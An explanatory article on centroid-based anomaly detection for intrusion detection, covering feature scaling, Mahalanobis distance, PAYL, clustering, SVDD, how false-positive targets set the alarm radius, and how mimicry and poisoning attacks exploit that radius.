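# Centroid-based anomaly detection for intrusion detection: false-positive targets, distance thresholds and mimicry

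## Anomaly detection, false alarms and mimicry

Centroid-based anomaly detection detects intrusions into computers and networks by comparing new events with normal activity. A program first observes normal activity, turns each event into a list of numbers and takes the mean of those lists, the centroid. It then raises an alarm whenever a new event lies farther from the centroid than a fixed distance, the radius. Because the method needs no description of any attack, it can in principle catch one that nobody has seen before. However, it misses any attack whose numbers fall within the radius. Attackers have some control over those numbers, so they can sometimes disguise an attack as normal activity, which is called a mimicry attack.

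### What an intrusion detection system watches

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network for signs that someone is violating its security rules. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts these systems by what they monitor. Network-based systems read packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Network behaviour analysis looks for unusual flows of traffic between machines. Host-based systems monitor a single computer's running processes, log files and file changes. Wireless systems check the wireless protocols themselves. Scarfone and Mell (2007) describe this classification at length in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*. NIST drafted a revision of that guide in 2012 but retired it, so the 2007 version is still the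 latest final one.

All of these data sources have gaps. Debar (2021), in *Security Operations & Incident Management*, notes that encryption hides the contents of packets, and that routers often count only one packet in several thousand when they summarise flows, so small events can go unrecorded. On a single machine, a detector can follow system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. This record is very detailed, but collecting it in full used to slow machines so badly that most operating systems dropped the feature.

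There are two main ways to look for attacks in such data. A signature detector stores descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, and raises an alarm when the data match one. Snort, a well-known network detector, originally searched traffic for fixed strings of characters. Each signature belongs to a known attack, so every alarm comes with an explanation, which Debar considers the main advantage of the approach. The drawback is that someone has to write a signature for every new attack, and minor changes to an old attack can get it past the existing signature, as Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, point out.

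An anomaly detector holds a model of normal activity instead, and raises an alarm at whatever does not fit. This is how it can catch new attacks, provided that they leave some trace in the data the detector records. But an alarm then means only that something is unusual. It may be an intruder, or it may be a new backup program, and an analyst who knows the system has to find out which. Debar advises operators to expect a period of testing before they rely on such a detector, and to repeat it when they upgrade their systems. (A related approach skips the learning: engineers write down the permitted behaviour from a protocol's standard or a program's code, and the detector looks for breaches.)

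### From a connection to three numbers

Zeek is an open-source program that writes a line of data for each connection on a network. The manual page for Zeek's *conn.log* gives two real examples. In one, a computer requested a web page over a connection that lasted 0.254 seconds, sending 77 bytes and receiving 295. In the other, it looked up an internet address in 0.067 seconds, sending 62 bytes and receiving 141.

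A designer prepares such records for a detector by choosing the properties that matter, called features, and writing their values in a fixed order. With duration, bytes sent and bytes received as features, the web request becomes the feature vector x = (0.254, 77, 295), whose length d is 3. Real detectors often use many more features. PAYL, a 2004 detector for network payloads, uses 256, the frequency of each possible byte value.

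Once events are vectors, a program can calculate how far apart they are, but the units get in the way. The two connections differ by 0.187 in duration and by 154 in bytes received, so the byte count would swamp everything else. Anindya and Kantarcioglu, in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection Using Centroid-based Clustering*, deal with this in the standard way: they subtract each feature's minimum and divide by its range, which puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that durations on this network run from 0 to 1 second and byte counts from 0 to 1,000. The web request is then (0.254, 0.077, 0.295) and the address lookup (0.067, 0.062, 0.141), and the straight-line distance between them is

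√(0.187² + 0.015² + 0.154²) ≈ 0.24.

The vector records how many bytes the computer sent (77), but not their contents. Any other connection with the same duration and the same two byte counts produces the same three numbers, whatever it carried. This loss of information is deliberate, because a detector has to generalise from its training data to new events, but it can also let an attack pass as normal traffic.

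### Moving the threshold

In this example, the web request represents normal activity, and the detector raises an alarm when a connection is farther from it than a threshold. (A real centroid detector would measure distance from the mean of many connections.) Of the four connections below, the address lookup is real and the other three are invented.

| Connection | Duration (s) | Bytes sent | Bytes received | Distance from the web request |
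|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address lookup, harmless | 0.067 | 62 | 141 | 0.24 |
| Small theft of data | 0.400 | 450 | 300 | 0.40 |
| Long web form, harmless | 0.600 | 550 | 300 | 0.59 |
| Large theft of data | 0.900 | 900 | 300 | 1.05 |

With the threshold at 0.3, both thefts and the web form raise an alarm. The web form is a false positive, a harmless event that raises an alarm. The false-positive rate, written α, is the share of normal events that raise an alarm, which here is one in three, counting the web request. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, which here is two out of two.

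Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false alarm, but the detector then misses the small theft. This missed attack is a false negative, and it lowers the detection rate to one half. At 0.5 the detector both flags the harmless form and misses the small theft. No threshold classifies all five connections correctly, because the harmless form lies farther from the centroid than the small theft. Only different features or a boundary of another shape could separate the two. Debar therefore recommends that anyone testing a detector publish the whole receiver operating characteristic, the curve of one error against the other, instead of the result at a single setting.

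Whether false positives or false negatives are worse depends on the application. Anindya and Kantarcioglu assign a weight to each error, and argue that a spam filter should above all avoid blocking legitimate mail, whereas a network detector should above all avoid missing an attack. In practice, harmless events are so numerous that operators are pushed towards avoiding false alarms instead. On a network with a million normal connections a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms daily. If there are also ten attacks a day and the detector catches them all, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Debar warns that analysts who face thousands of mostly false alerts risk overlooking the one that matters. Attackers can deliberately add to the false alarms by sending unusual but harmless traffic until the administrator gives up on the system.

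There is steady pressure to meet a very low false-positive target, and the simple way to do so with a centroid detector is to enlarge the radius. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, warns that anomaly detectors need very low rates of both false positives and false negatives, and that trying to achieve this leaves them susceptible to attack. It cites other researchers for this point and gives no figure.

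### Disguising an attack as permitted behaviour

Inoue and Somayaji trace the idea of mimicry to Ptacek and Newsham, who described it for networks in 1998, and to Wagner and Dean, who briefly raised it in 2001 as a problem for detectors that monitor programs. Wagner and Soto (2002) studied it in detail in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. The name comes from a biological analogy. The detector they attacked was modelled on the immune system, and a successful mimic passes for part of the body.

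That detector, pH, compared a program's system calls with stored patterns rather than with a centroid. During training, it stored the short patterns it found in each run of six consecutive calls. Afterwards, it counted any run of six that did not fit those patterns as a mismatch. It then slowed the program down, doubling the delay for each mismatch among the last 128 calls.

Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a file server handling hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it detected an off-the-shelf attack on that server. They then expressed the attacker's problem in a form a computer can solve. A is the set of system call sequences that raise no alarm, and M is the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when at least one sequence belongs to both sets. M is very large, because almost any system call can serve as filler without affecting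 the attack.

Their first search found nothing because three of the calls in the original attack could not appear in any permitted sequence, whatever filler was added. They rewrote the attack without those calls, gave it a different but still harmful ending, and searched again. The program found a sequence with no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have let pH detect it. The work took a few hours once the software existed.

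Wagner and Soto confirmed the result with a stricter relative of pH, but they never built the sequence into a working attack or ran it against a protected machine. They tried one attack on one program, which they wrote was enough to show that the risk exists but not how large it is. The attacker also had to use something other than the original attack. Inoue and Somayaji add that a 2003 detector by Kruegel and colleagues, which examines the arguments passed with each call, could detect this sequence because the filler calls tended to have strange arguments. An attack disguised from a detector that uses one set of features may therefore be visible to a detector that uses another.

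The condition applies to centroid detectors almost unchanged. A becomes the accepted region, which is every feature vector within the radius of the centroid, and M becomes the vectors of every version of the attack that still does its harm. In the table above, an attacker who settles for the small theft instead of the large one moves from a distance of 1.05 to 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 lets the connection through. Anindya and Kantarcioglu limit how much each feature can change, on the grounds that an attack moved too far loses its use to the attacker. NIST adds that the altered numbers must still describe traffic that could exist, and that methods borrowed from image recognition often fail to meet this requirement.

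### An attacker who knows the detector

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what it has learned. They argued that a popular detector's code will leak, and that attackers can predict what it learns because the normal behaviour of a standard program depends mostly on its version and configuration, and they can study the same program on other machines. They compared this with cryptography, where designers expect experts to attack a cipher before anyone trusts it, and recommended that every paper proposing a new detector analyse how attackers might evade it.

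NIST calls an attack made with full knowledge of the system a white-box attack and treats it as a worst-case test. Real attackers often use cruder methods. In a study NIST describes, researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that were built to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not computed an optimal disguise. Testing the worst case is still worthwhile because a detector that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one with the same means, while the reverse does not follow. But full knowledge is a stronger assumption for some detectors than for others. Wagner and Soto did not measure how well an attacker could predict a particular site's model, and a company's network traffic is presumably harder to guess than the behaviour of a standard file server.

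Inoue and Somayaji thought the field worried too much about mimicry. Of the attacks in the 1996 study that launched system-call monitoring, they found only one that an attacker could reasonably have disguised this way. The rest abused features that the programs already had. Detectors built to resist mimicry either needed more training and raised more false alarms, or did not learn from observed behaviour and could not detect other kinds of attack. They blamed training requirements and the expectation of false alarms, rather than mimicry, for keeping anomaly detection out of everyday use. Their argument is fair, but it concerns program monitors. In a centroid detector, the radius affects both problems, because increasing it to reduce false alarms also gives a disguised attack more room.

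### Mimicry and poisoning

An attacker can also alter the detector instead of disguising the attack. Many detectors retrain at intervals to keep up with changes in normal activity, and in a poisoning attack, someone who supplies part of the training data uses it to influence what the detector learns. Against a centroid detector, the attacker sends inputs chosen to move the centroid towards a planned attack until that attack falls within the radius. Success depends largely on how much of the training traffic the attacker supplies.

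NIST distinguishes poisoning, which happens while a model is learning, from evasion, which happens once the model is in use and includes attacks like mimicry. In the example, mimicry shrinks the large theft until its distance falls below the threshold, whereas poisoning moves the reference point until it is near the large theft. A detector trained on clean data and never retrained is immune to this kind of poisoning but is still fully exposed to mimicry.

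Once the detector is fixed, an attacker's options depend on the size and location of the region it accepts as normal. Operators want almost no false alarms, so they set a very low false-positive target, and a centroid model reduces all normal activity to a single point, the mean. How does this combination help an attacker?

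## Modelling normal traffic by its mean

For n normal training events with feature vectors x₁ to xₙ, the centroid is their mean:

c = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

The detector raises an alarm for a new event x if its distance from the centroid, ||x − c||, exceeds the radius r. This is the whole method as Kloft and Laskov (2010) define it in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The operator usually sets r from a false-positive target, since averaging does not determine it.

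### Five connections worked by hand

Suppose a detector trains on five invented connections with two features, duration and bytes sent. The last column gives the vectors with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example, using ranges of 0.4 seconds and 400 bytes.

| Connection | Duration (s) | Bytes sent | Scaled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 200 | (0, 0.25) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 100 | (0.25, 0) |
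| 3 | 0.3 | 300 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4 | 0.4 | 500 | (0.75, 1) |
| 5 | 0.5 | 400 | (1, 0.75) |

Each scaled feature sums to 2.5 over the five connections, so the centroid is (0.5, 0.5). Connection 3 lies on the centroid and the other four are each √(0.5² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.56 away, so a radius of 0.6 accepts all five.

A new connection lasts 0.9 seconds and sends 300 bytes. The detector scales these values with the minimum and range from training, which gives (2, 0.5). The scaled point is 1.5 from the centroid, and the detector raises an alarm.

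Without scaling, the detector would miss the new connection. It is only 0.6 away from the unscaled centroid, (0.3, 300), while connection 4, which is normal, is 200 away because of its byte count. Any radius large enough to include connection 4 would also include a 300-byte connection that lasted three minutes.

Scaling to the range 0 to 1 works poorly for the many network features that are usually small but occasionally enormous, because a single enormous value stretches the range until all the others look alike. Arshad and Chan (2003), in *Identifying Outliers via Clustering for Anomaly Detection*, illustrate this with a feature whose values are roughly 0, 2, 6, 54 and 2,980. After ordinary scaling, 54 lies less than 0.02 from zero, but it lies 0.5 away if the designer takes logarithms first. They also tried the other common method, expressing each value as a number of standard deviations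 from the mean. It performed worse, because a few extreme values distort both the mean and the standard deviation. Extreme values also distort the centroid, which is itself a mean. Some detectors use the median of each feature instead, as *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining* (2026) notes.

Scaling therefore involves a judgement about which differences matter. In *Traffic Anomaly Detection Using K-Means Clustering*, Münz, Li and Carle (2007) divided the packet and byte counts by 5 and left the number of communicating pairs of machines unchanged, which gave the pairs more influence on the distance. They chose these weights by hand, having found by trial that they worked well. Such choices may not carry over to other attacks, as *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that a distance measure chosen on known attacks often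 does not generalise to new ones.

### Mahalanobis distance

In the five training connections, the longer ones tend to send more bytes. Straight-line distance ignores this pattern. Suppose two new connections both last 0.46 seconds, but one sends 460 bytes and the other 140. Their scaled vectors are (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), and both lie 0.57 from the centroid, inside the radius. Only the first fits the pattern, because no training connection lasted as long as the second and sent so few bytes.

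Mahalanobis distance takes the pattern into account:

√((x − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − c))

Here S is the covariance matrix of the training data. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries are covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of features varies together. In the example both variances are 0.125 and the covariance is 0.1. The formula measures distance in standard deviations along the directions in which the data vary. The standard deviation is 0.47 along the rising diagonal, where duration and bytes grow together, and 0.16 across it.

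| New connection | Straight-line distance | Diagonal Mahalanobis | Full Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 s, 460 bytes | 0.57 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| 0.46 s, 140 bytes | 0.57 | 1.60 | 3.58 |
| 0.90 s, 300 bytes | 1.50 | 4.24 | 7.07 |

On the full measure, every training connection is within 1.58 of the centroid. A threshold of 2 accepts them and the 460-byte connection, and raises an alarm for the other two. The accepted region is now a tilted ellipse, three times as long as it is wide. With more features it becomes an ellipsoid.

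The drawback is the cost. With 256 features the matrix has 32,896 different entries to estimate, and Münz and colleagues point out that computing and inverting it is demanding when there are many features. A cheaper version keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero:

√(Σ (xⱼ − cⱼ)² / σⱼ²)

where j runs over the features and σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j. The accepted region is still an ellipsoid, narrow along steady features and wide along erratic ones, but it can no longer tilt. As the middle column shows, the diagonal version cannot tell the 460-byte connection from the 140-byte one.

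### PAYL

PAYL applies a simplified version of the diagonal measure to a packet's payload, the data it carries. Wang and Stolfo (2004) introduced PAYL in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* to catch worms on their first appearance. They examined the payload because a worm can arrive over a connection that otherwise looks ordinary.

PAYL calculates the frequency of each of the 256 byte values by dividing its count by the payload length. During training, it computes the mean and standard deviation of each frequency. Both are necessary because a byte that always makes up 2% of the payload can have the same mean as one that varies between 0% and 4%, but a frequency of 4% is suspicious only for the first.

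Byte frequencies vary with the service and the payload length, so a single mean would describe a server's traffic poorly. Encrypted logins contain all byte values about equally often, while typed commands consist mostly of printable characters, and long payloads are more likely than short ones to hold pictures or programs. PAYL therefore keeps a separate model for each combination of payload length and port (the number that identifies a network service, such as 80 for the web). Five ports with ten lengths each would need 50 centroids.

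PAYL compares a new payload with the model for its port and length. To save computing time, Wang and Stolfo replaced the squares and the square root of the diagonal formula with absolute values:

score = Σ |xⱼ − cⱼ| / (σⱼ + s)

The sum runs over the 256 byte values. The smoothing constant s, set to 0.001, prevents division by zero when a byte never occurred in training or always had the same frequency. It also determines how much unfamiliar bytes add to PAYL's score. If a byte that never occurred in training makes up a quarter of a new payload, it alone adds 0.25 / 0.001 = 250 to the score.

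This form of the score suggests a natural threshold. If every byte frequency is one standard deviation from its mean, each of the 256 terms is about 1 and the score is about 256. A threshold of 256 therefore allows one standard deviation per byte value, but only on average. A payload also passes if half the byte values are two standard deviations off and the other half match their means exactly. (Because the score adds absolute values, the accepted region has flat faces and corners, like a diamond, and is not a true ellipsoid.)

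Training a separate model for every length can leave some models with too little data. PAYL therefore merges models for neighbouring lengths when their mean frequencies are similar. In the main test, this cut the number of centroids from 11,583 to 4,065. Wang and Stolfo report that the merged models always did better than the unmerged ones.

### How PAYL did on the 1999 DARPA data

The main test used traffic that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had simulated in 1999 to evaluate intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency. Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on two weeks of attack-free traffic and tested it on two weeks that contained 201 attacks. They excluded attacks that could not appear in PAYL's input, such as those that carry no payload, which left 97. They then set a threshold for each port that kept the port's false-positive rate below 1%.

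PAYL detected 57 of the 97 attacks (59%) when it modelled whole packets, and 55 when it modelled only the first 100 bytes of each packet. Results varied a great deal between services. On web traffic, PAYL detected nearly all attacks with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, because the attacks were often malformed requests that looked nothing like normal ones. It did worse on email and remote logins, where people type whatever they like. For example, it had trouble detecting a fake email with a link to a malicious website, in which even the address looked normal.

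These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Wang and Stolfo chose the smoothing constant because it gave the best result on this dataset, and they acknowledge problems with how the traffic was simulated. Arshad and Chan, who used the same data, mention earlier work showing that quirks of the simulation make some attacks easy to detect. A false-positive rate of 1% is also high in practice. The test contained 2.4 million packets with payloads, so this rate would allow up to about 24,000 false alarms in two weeks.

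A second test used real traffic to the web server of Columbia's computer science department. With the threshold at 256, PAYL was trained on 45 hours of traffic from August 2003 and then flagged 0.0084% of the same packets. When Wang and Stolfo gave it a day's traffic from September, it flagged 1.3%. Those packets included a worm, Code Red II, and a second real attack, but many of the alarms came from PDF files, which people were uploading because it was student application season. PDF files contain many unprintable characters, and hardly any had reached the server in August.

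### Several centroids

If a web server receives both text and PDF files, a single mean for the service lies between the two and describes neither well. The next version of PAYL (Wang, Cretu and Stolfo, 2005, *Anomalous Payload-based Worm Detection and Signature Generation*) therefore keeps several centroids for each payload length, so that text, PDF files and images can each have their own. Each centroid has its own threshold, so the accepted region becomes a collection of smaller regions, and PAYL raises an alarm only if a packet falls outside all of them.

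K-means clustering is a common way to find such centroids. The designer chooses the number of clusters, K, and the program starts with K provisional centroids. It assigns each training vector to the nearest centroid, recomputes each centroid as the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Münz and colleagues applied this to summaries of traffic over short intervals. They set K to 2, expecting one cluster of normal intervals and one of anomalous ones, to be labelled by hand or by a rule of thumb. They flagged a new interval if it lay too far from the normal centroid or closer to the anomalous one.

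*An Adaptive Cyber-Resilient Framework for P2P Energy Trading under Optimal Stealthy Attacks* (2026) describes a detector to protect a market in which households trade electricity. The detector gives each normal centroid its own covariance matrix and takes the smallest of the resulting Mahalanobis distances.

There is no agreed way to choose K, and Münz and colleagues left the question open. Normal traffic may not have a natural number of clusters. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, found that most studies that describe how they prepared their data accept its labels, which put all harmless traffic into a single class. Wilkinson and Thomson also ran several clustering methods on the harmless traffic in three standard datasets, and the methods divided it differently.

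### Kernels and learned features

Another way to get a region that follows the data more closely is to keep a single mean but compute it in a different space. A kernel is a function k(x, z) that measures how similar two events are. It corresponds to an inner product between transformed versions of the events, φ(x) and φ(z), and a program can calculate distances between the transformed events without ever computing φ. The squared distance from a new event z to the mean of the transformed training events is

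k(z, z) − (2/n) Σ k(z, xᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where i and j both run over the training events. The last term is the same for every new event. With the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−||x − z||² / 2w²), the first term is always 1, so only the middle term matters. The score is then low when z closely resembles some of the training events, even if it is far from their ordinary mean. As Kloft and Laskov note, the accepted region can take almost any shape this way.

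In the example with five connections, a Gaussian kernel of width w = 0.2 gives an average similarity to the training events of 0.27 for the 460-byte connection and 0.005 for the 140-byte connection. Straight-line distance from the ordinary mean could not separate the two. But with a kernel like this, the detector must compare every new event with all n training events, whereas the ordinary method needs only one comparison.

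A neural network can learn the transformation instead, which keeps the single comparison. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025) train a network to place normal connections close together and randomly altered copies of them far away. They then score each connection by its distance from the mean of the normal ones. On a dataset of 1.8 million connections, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen normal connection 96% of the time, averaged over 13 types of attack. The best of eight other anomaly detectors reached 93%. However, this measure covers all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms, so it does not show how the detector performs at a very low false-positive rate.

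### Fitting the ball instead of taking the mean

Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed, fits the centre and the radius together. It looks for a small ball that contains most of the training events, by choosing the centre a and radius R that minimise

R² + λ Σ ξᵢ, subject to ||xᵢ − a||² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The term ξᵢ measures how far event i lies outside the ball, and λ controls how heavily such events are penalised. Chang, Lee and Lin show in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that if λ is greater than 1, the solution is the smallest ball that contains every training event. If λ is less than 1/n, the radius shrinks to zero and the best centre is the mean. A centroid detector is therefore a special case of SVDD with a radius that has to be set separately.

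The two centres can be far apart, because the mean depends on how often each kind of event occurs, while the smallest ball depends only on the outermost events. For the five connections, the centres coincide. If connection 1 occurs 96 times and the others once each, the smallest ball stays where it was, with a radius of 0.56, but the mean moves to (0.025, 0.26), close to connection 1. A ball around the mean then needs a radius of 1.09 to contain all the training events, so its area is almost four times that of the smallest ball.

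Fitting the centre does not always improve detection, though. In *Intrusion detection in unlabeled data with quarter-sphere Support Vector Machines*, Laskov, Schäfer and Kotenko (2004) compared a fitted ball with one whose centre they fixed at the mean of the transformed data. On connection records from an earlier DARPA evaluation, the ball with the fixed centre detected more attacks at low false-positive rates. They attributed this to the features, most of which cannot be negative and are usually close to zero. A fitted ball can exclude some of the very common events with values near zero. The optimisation also took much less computation with the centre fixed.

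### Why designers chose the mean

The mean appeals to designers because it requires no examples of attacks and the training data can include some attacks, as long as they are rare. PAYL still detected Code Red II after training on the September traffic that contained it. But when Laskov and colleagues raised the share of attacks in the data from 1% to 20%, accuracy fell noticeably, probably because the attacks shifted the mean towards them.

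Modelling normal traffic by its mean also takes little computation. Adding a new event to the mean takes the same amount of work however many events came before, so the model is easy to keep up to date. Checking an event takes a single distance calculation. In unoptimised code on an ordinary computer of the time, PAYL checked 100 megabytes of whole packets in 16 seconds, or about 50 megabits per second. By contrast, a detector that looks for the most similar training event has to search through all of them, and Wilkie and colleagues note that a modern network may produce millions of connections a day.

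A detector could instead estimate how common every possible kind of event is and raise an alarm at the rare ones. Kloft and Laskov consider this needlessly hard, since it takes a lot of data when there are many features, and a detector only has to decide whether one particular event is unusual. Using distance from the mean as a stand-in for rarity avoids the problem. But it can fail, as with the 140-byte connection, which lies within the radius even though nothing like it occurred in training.

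## Setting the radius from a false-positive target

The mean determines where a centroid detector's accepted region lies, but not how large it is. To set the radius r, an operator usually decides what share of normal events may raise an alarm, then makes r just large enough to stay within that share. This false-positive target is often 0.1% or lower, because attacks are so rare that false alarms easily outnumber real ones.

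### Why the target is so low

As in the earlier example, take a network with a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. At α = 0.001, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument using Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of events that are attacks (the base rate) and D is the detection rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

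πD / (πD + (1 − π)α)

In the example π is 0.00001, which gives the following results.

| α | False alarms a day | Real alarms if D = 1 | Real alarms if D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 50% | 33% |

Halving the detection rate at most halves the share of alarms that are real, while dividing α by ten can increase that share almost tenfold. Axelsson therefore concluded that the limiting factor for a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise attacks.

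Axelsson's example was a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection, 66% of alarms are real at a false-positive rate of α = 0.00001, but only about 2% are real at α = 0.001. If the detector groups records in tens, the higher rate produces 100 false alarms a day. One person could check that many, but Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care about the alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Several of the intrusion detectors whose published results he compared had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example required.

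Axelsson acknowledged that the frequency of attacks in this argument is a guess. Heberlein (2007), in *Statistical Problems with Statistical-based Intrusion Detection*, made a more pessimistic guess. He assumed a department with 200 workstations, each producing five million audit records a day, and four attacks a year that no signature can catch. Even if the department accepts 999 false alarms for every true alarm, a detector that catches 85% of these attacks needs a false-positive rate below 0.0000000093, which Heberlein thought was probably unrealistic.

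A suitable false-positive target also depends on what counts as an event. Heberlein compared two imaginary products that both detect 85% of attacks. One checks each program launch and has a false-positive rate of 0.001. The other checks each system call, of which there are 200 per launch, and has a rate of 0.00001. If one launch in 50,000 is an attack, 1.7% of the first product's alarms are real, but only 0.8% of the second's are, even though its false-positive rate is a hundred times lower. By contrast, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses α = 0.001 for data that arrive every ten seconds, which gives about one false alarm every three hours.

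The calculation probably overstates the work because it counts every false alarm as a separate job. An analyst who has identified a new backup program can dismiss all the alarms it caused at once. Even so, at a million events a day, a target of 1% would be unworkable and 0.1% would be barely tolerable.

### The quantile rule

Once the operator has chosen a target false-positive rate α, the simplest rule is to set r at the (1 − α) quantile of normal events' distances from the centroid. With 10,000 normal events and α = 0.001, the operator places r so that ten of the events lie beyond it. The rule works for any numerical score. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) applies it to a detector that monitors the messages between a car's components and does not use a centroid.

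The operator should measure these distances on held-out normal events, which were not used in training, because a mean lies slightly closer to the events it was computed from than to new ones. With n training events, the average squared distance to the mean is the total variance of the features multiplied by 1 − 1/n for the training events and by 1 + 1/n for new events. For 250 training events the gap is under 1%, but it can be much wider for a detector like PAYL, which gives very high scores to byte values that happened not to occur in training. A radius set on the training events is then too small, and the detector raises more false alarms than the operator intended.

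The quantile rule requires that future normal events resemble the held-out ones and that there are enough held-out events to estimate the quantile. It does not require the distances to follow a particular distribution.

### Other ways to set the radius

A common shortcut is to set r = μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal distances. This needs little data because the operator estimates only two numbers, but the resulting false-positive rate depends on the shape of the distribution. In Heberlein's single-feature example, clients send a server 50 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the detector raises an alarm at four standard deviations above the mean, or 90 bytes. If the byte counts follow a Gaussian distribution, about 0.003% of normal transfers exceed this limit. For other shapes, the share can be as high as 5.9%. To meet a false-positive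 target of 0.1%, k has to be 3.1 for a Gaussian distribution, but 31.6 to be safe for every shape.

The operator can also fit a distribution, such as a log-normal, to the distances of normal events and set r from its tail. This gives a radius even for targets far below one in n, but it assumes that the fit still holds beyond the farthest observed event, where there are no data to check it.

In the master's thesis *Methodologies to Enhance anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection*, Liao compared three threshold rules on nine sets of recorded traffic, using Kitsune, a detector that scores traffic by how badly a group of neural networks reproduces it. The rules were a quantile, μ + kσ, and the median plus a multiple of the median absolute deviation. A few extreme scores hardly affect the median rule. Liao measured performance with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms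 that are real and runs from 0 to 1. The average F1 values were similar, at 0.40 for the quantile, 0.39 for μ + kσ and 0.37 for the median rule. The μ + kσ rule was the best on five datasets, but on one flooding attack its F1 fell almost to zero, against 0.59 for the quantile. Liao attributes this to a few very large scores, which inflated μ and σ and pushed the threshold far too high. In several of the datasets, more than a third of the packets belonged to attacks, so the F1 values are a poor guide to performance on a network where attacks are rare.

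Conformal calibration is a refinement of the quantile rule that comes with a guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. It compares a new event with n held-out normal events, the calibration set, and computes a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration events at least as far from the centroid) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is at most α. With 10,000 calibration events and α = 0.001, this rule sets r to the tenth-largest distance, so nine events lie beyond it instead of ten.

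The guarantee is that a normal event raises an alarm with probability at most α, for any distribution and any size of calibration set. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the events carries no information. The new event is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when it is ranked by distance with the n calibration events. Network traffic often violates this assumption because it varies with the time of day and successive events tend to be related.

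People still usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). PAYL's threshold of 256 is an example.

### What a low target costs

How much larger the radius has to be for a lower target depends on how the normal distances are distributed. The easiest case to calculate is one in which the d features are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 1. With two features, the probability that a normal event lies farther than r from the centroid is exp(−r²/2). Setting this equal to α gives

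r = √(−2 ln α)

With d features, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and r is the square root of its (1 − α) quantile. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a heavy-tailed case in which the probability of exceeding r falls only as 1/r³. It is scaled to give the same r as the two-feature case at α = 0.1.

| α | Gaussian, d = 2 | Gaussian, d = 100 | Heavy tail |
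|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 10.9 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 11.7 | 4.62 |
| 0.001 | 3.72 | 12.2 | 9.96 |
| 0.0001 | 4.29 | 12.7 | 21.5 |

In the Gaussian cases, reducing the false-positive rate a thousandfold doubles the radius for two features and increases it by only 17% for 100 features. The distances for 100 features are all large because the squared deviations add up, and a typical normal event is already about 10 from the centroid. With the heavy tail, the radius more than doubles each time α falls by a factor of ten, so the same thousandfold reduction makes it ten times as large.

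Real traffic can be worse than a smooth heavy tail, because it includes rare kinds of harmless activity that look nothing like the rest. Suppose that 99.5% of normal events follow the two-feature Gaussian distribution and the other 0.5% are file uploads at a distance of about 20 from the centroid. For a false-positive target of 0.01, a radius of 3.25 is enough, even though the detector flags every upload. For a target of 0.001, the detector has to accept most of the uploads, so the radius must be about 20. The accepted region then includes the space between the ordinary events and the uploads, where almost no normal events fall.

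### How many normal events the target needs

A target of one in a thousand is hard to verify with a small sample. If the true false-positive rate is 0.001, the probability that n independent normal events raise no alarm is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. An operator therefore needs about 3,000 normal events with no alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.001. Verifying a target of 0.00001 takes about 300,000 events, and Heberlein's department would need more than 300 million.

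These figures assume independent events, and 3,000 packets from one download provide much less evidence than 3,000 from different users. The requirement also applies separately to each threshold. If each of the 4,065 centroids in PAYL's main test had its own threshold and had to meet the target individually, calibration would take about 12 million packets.

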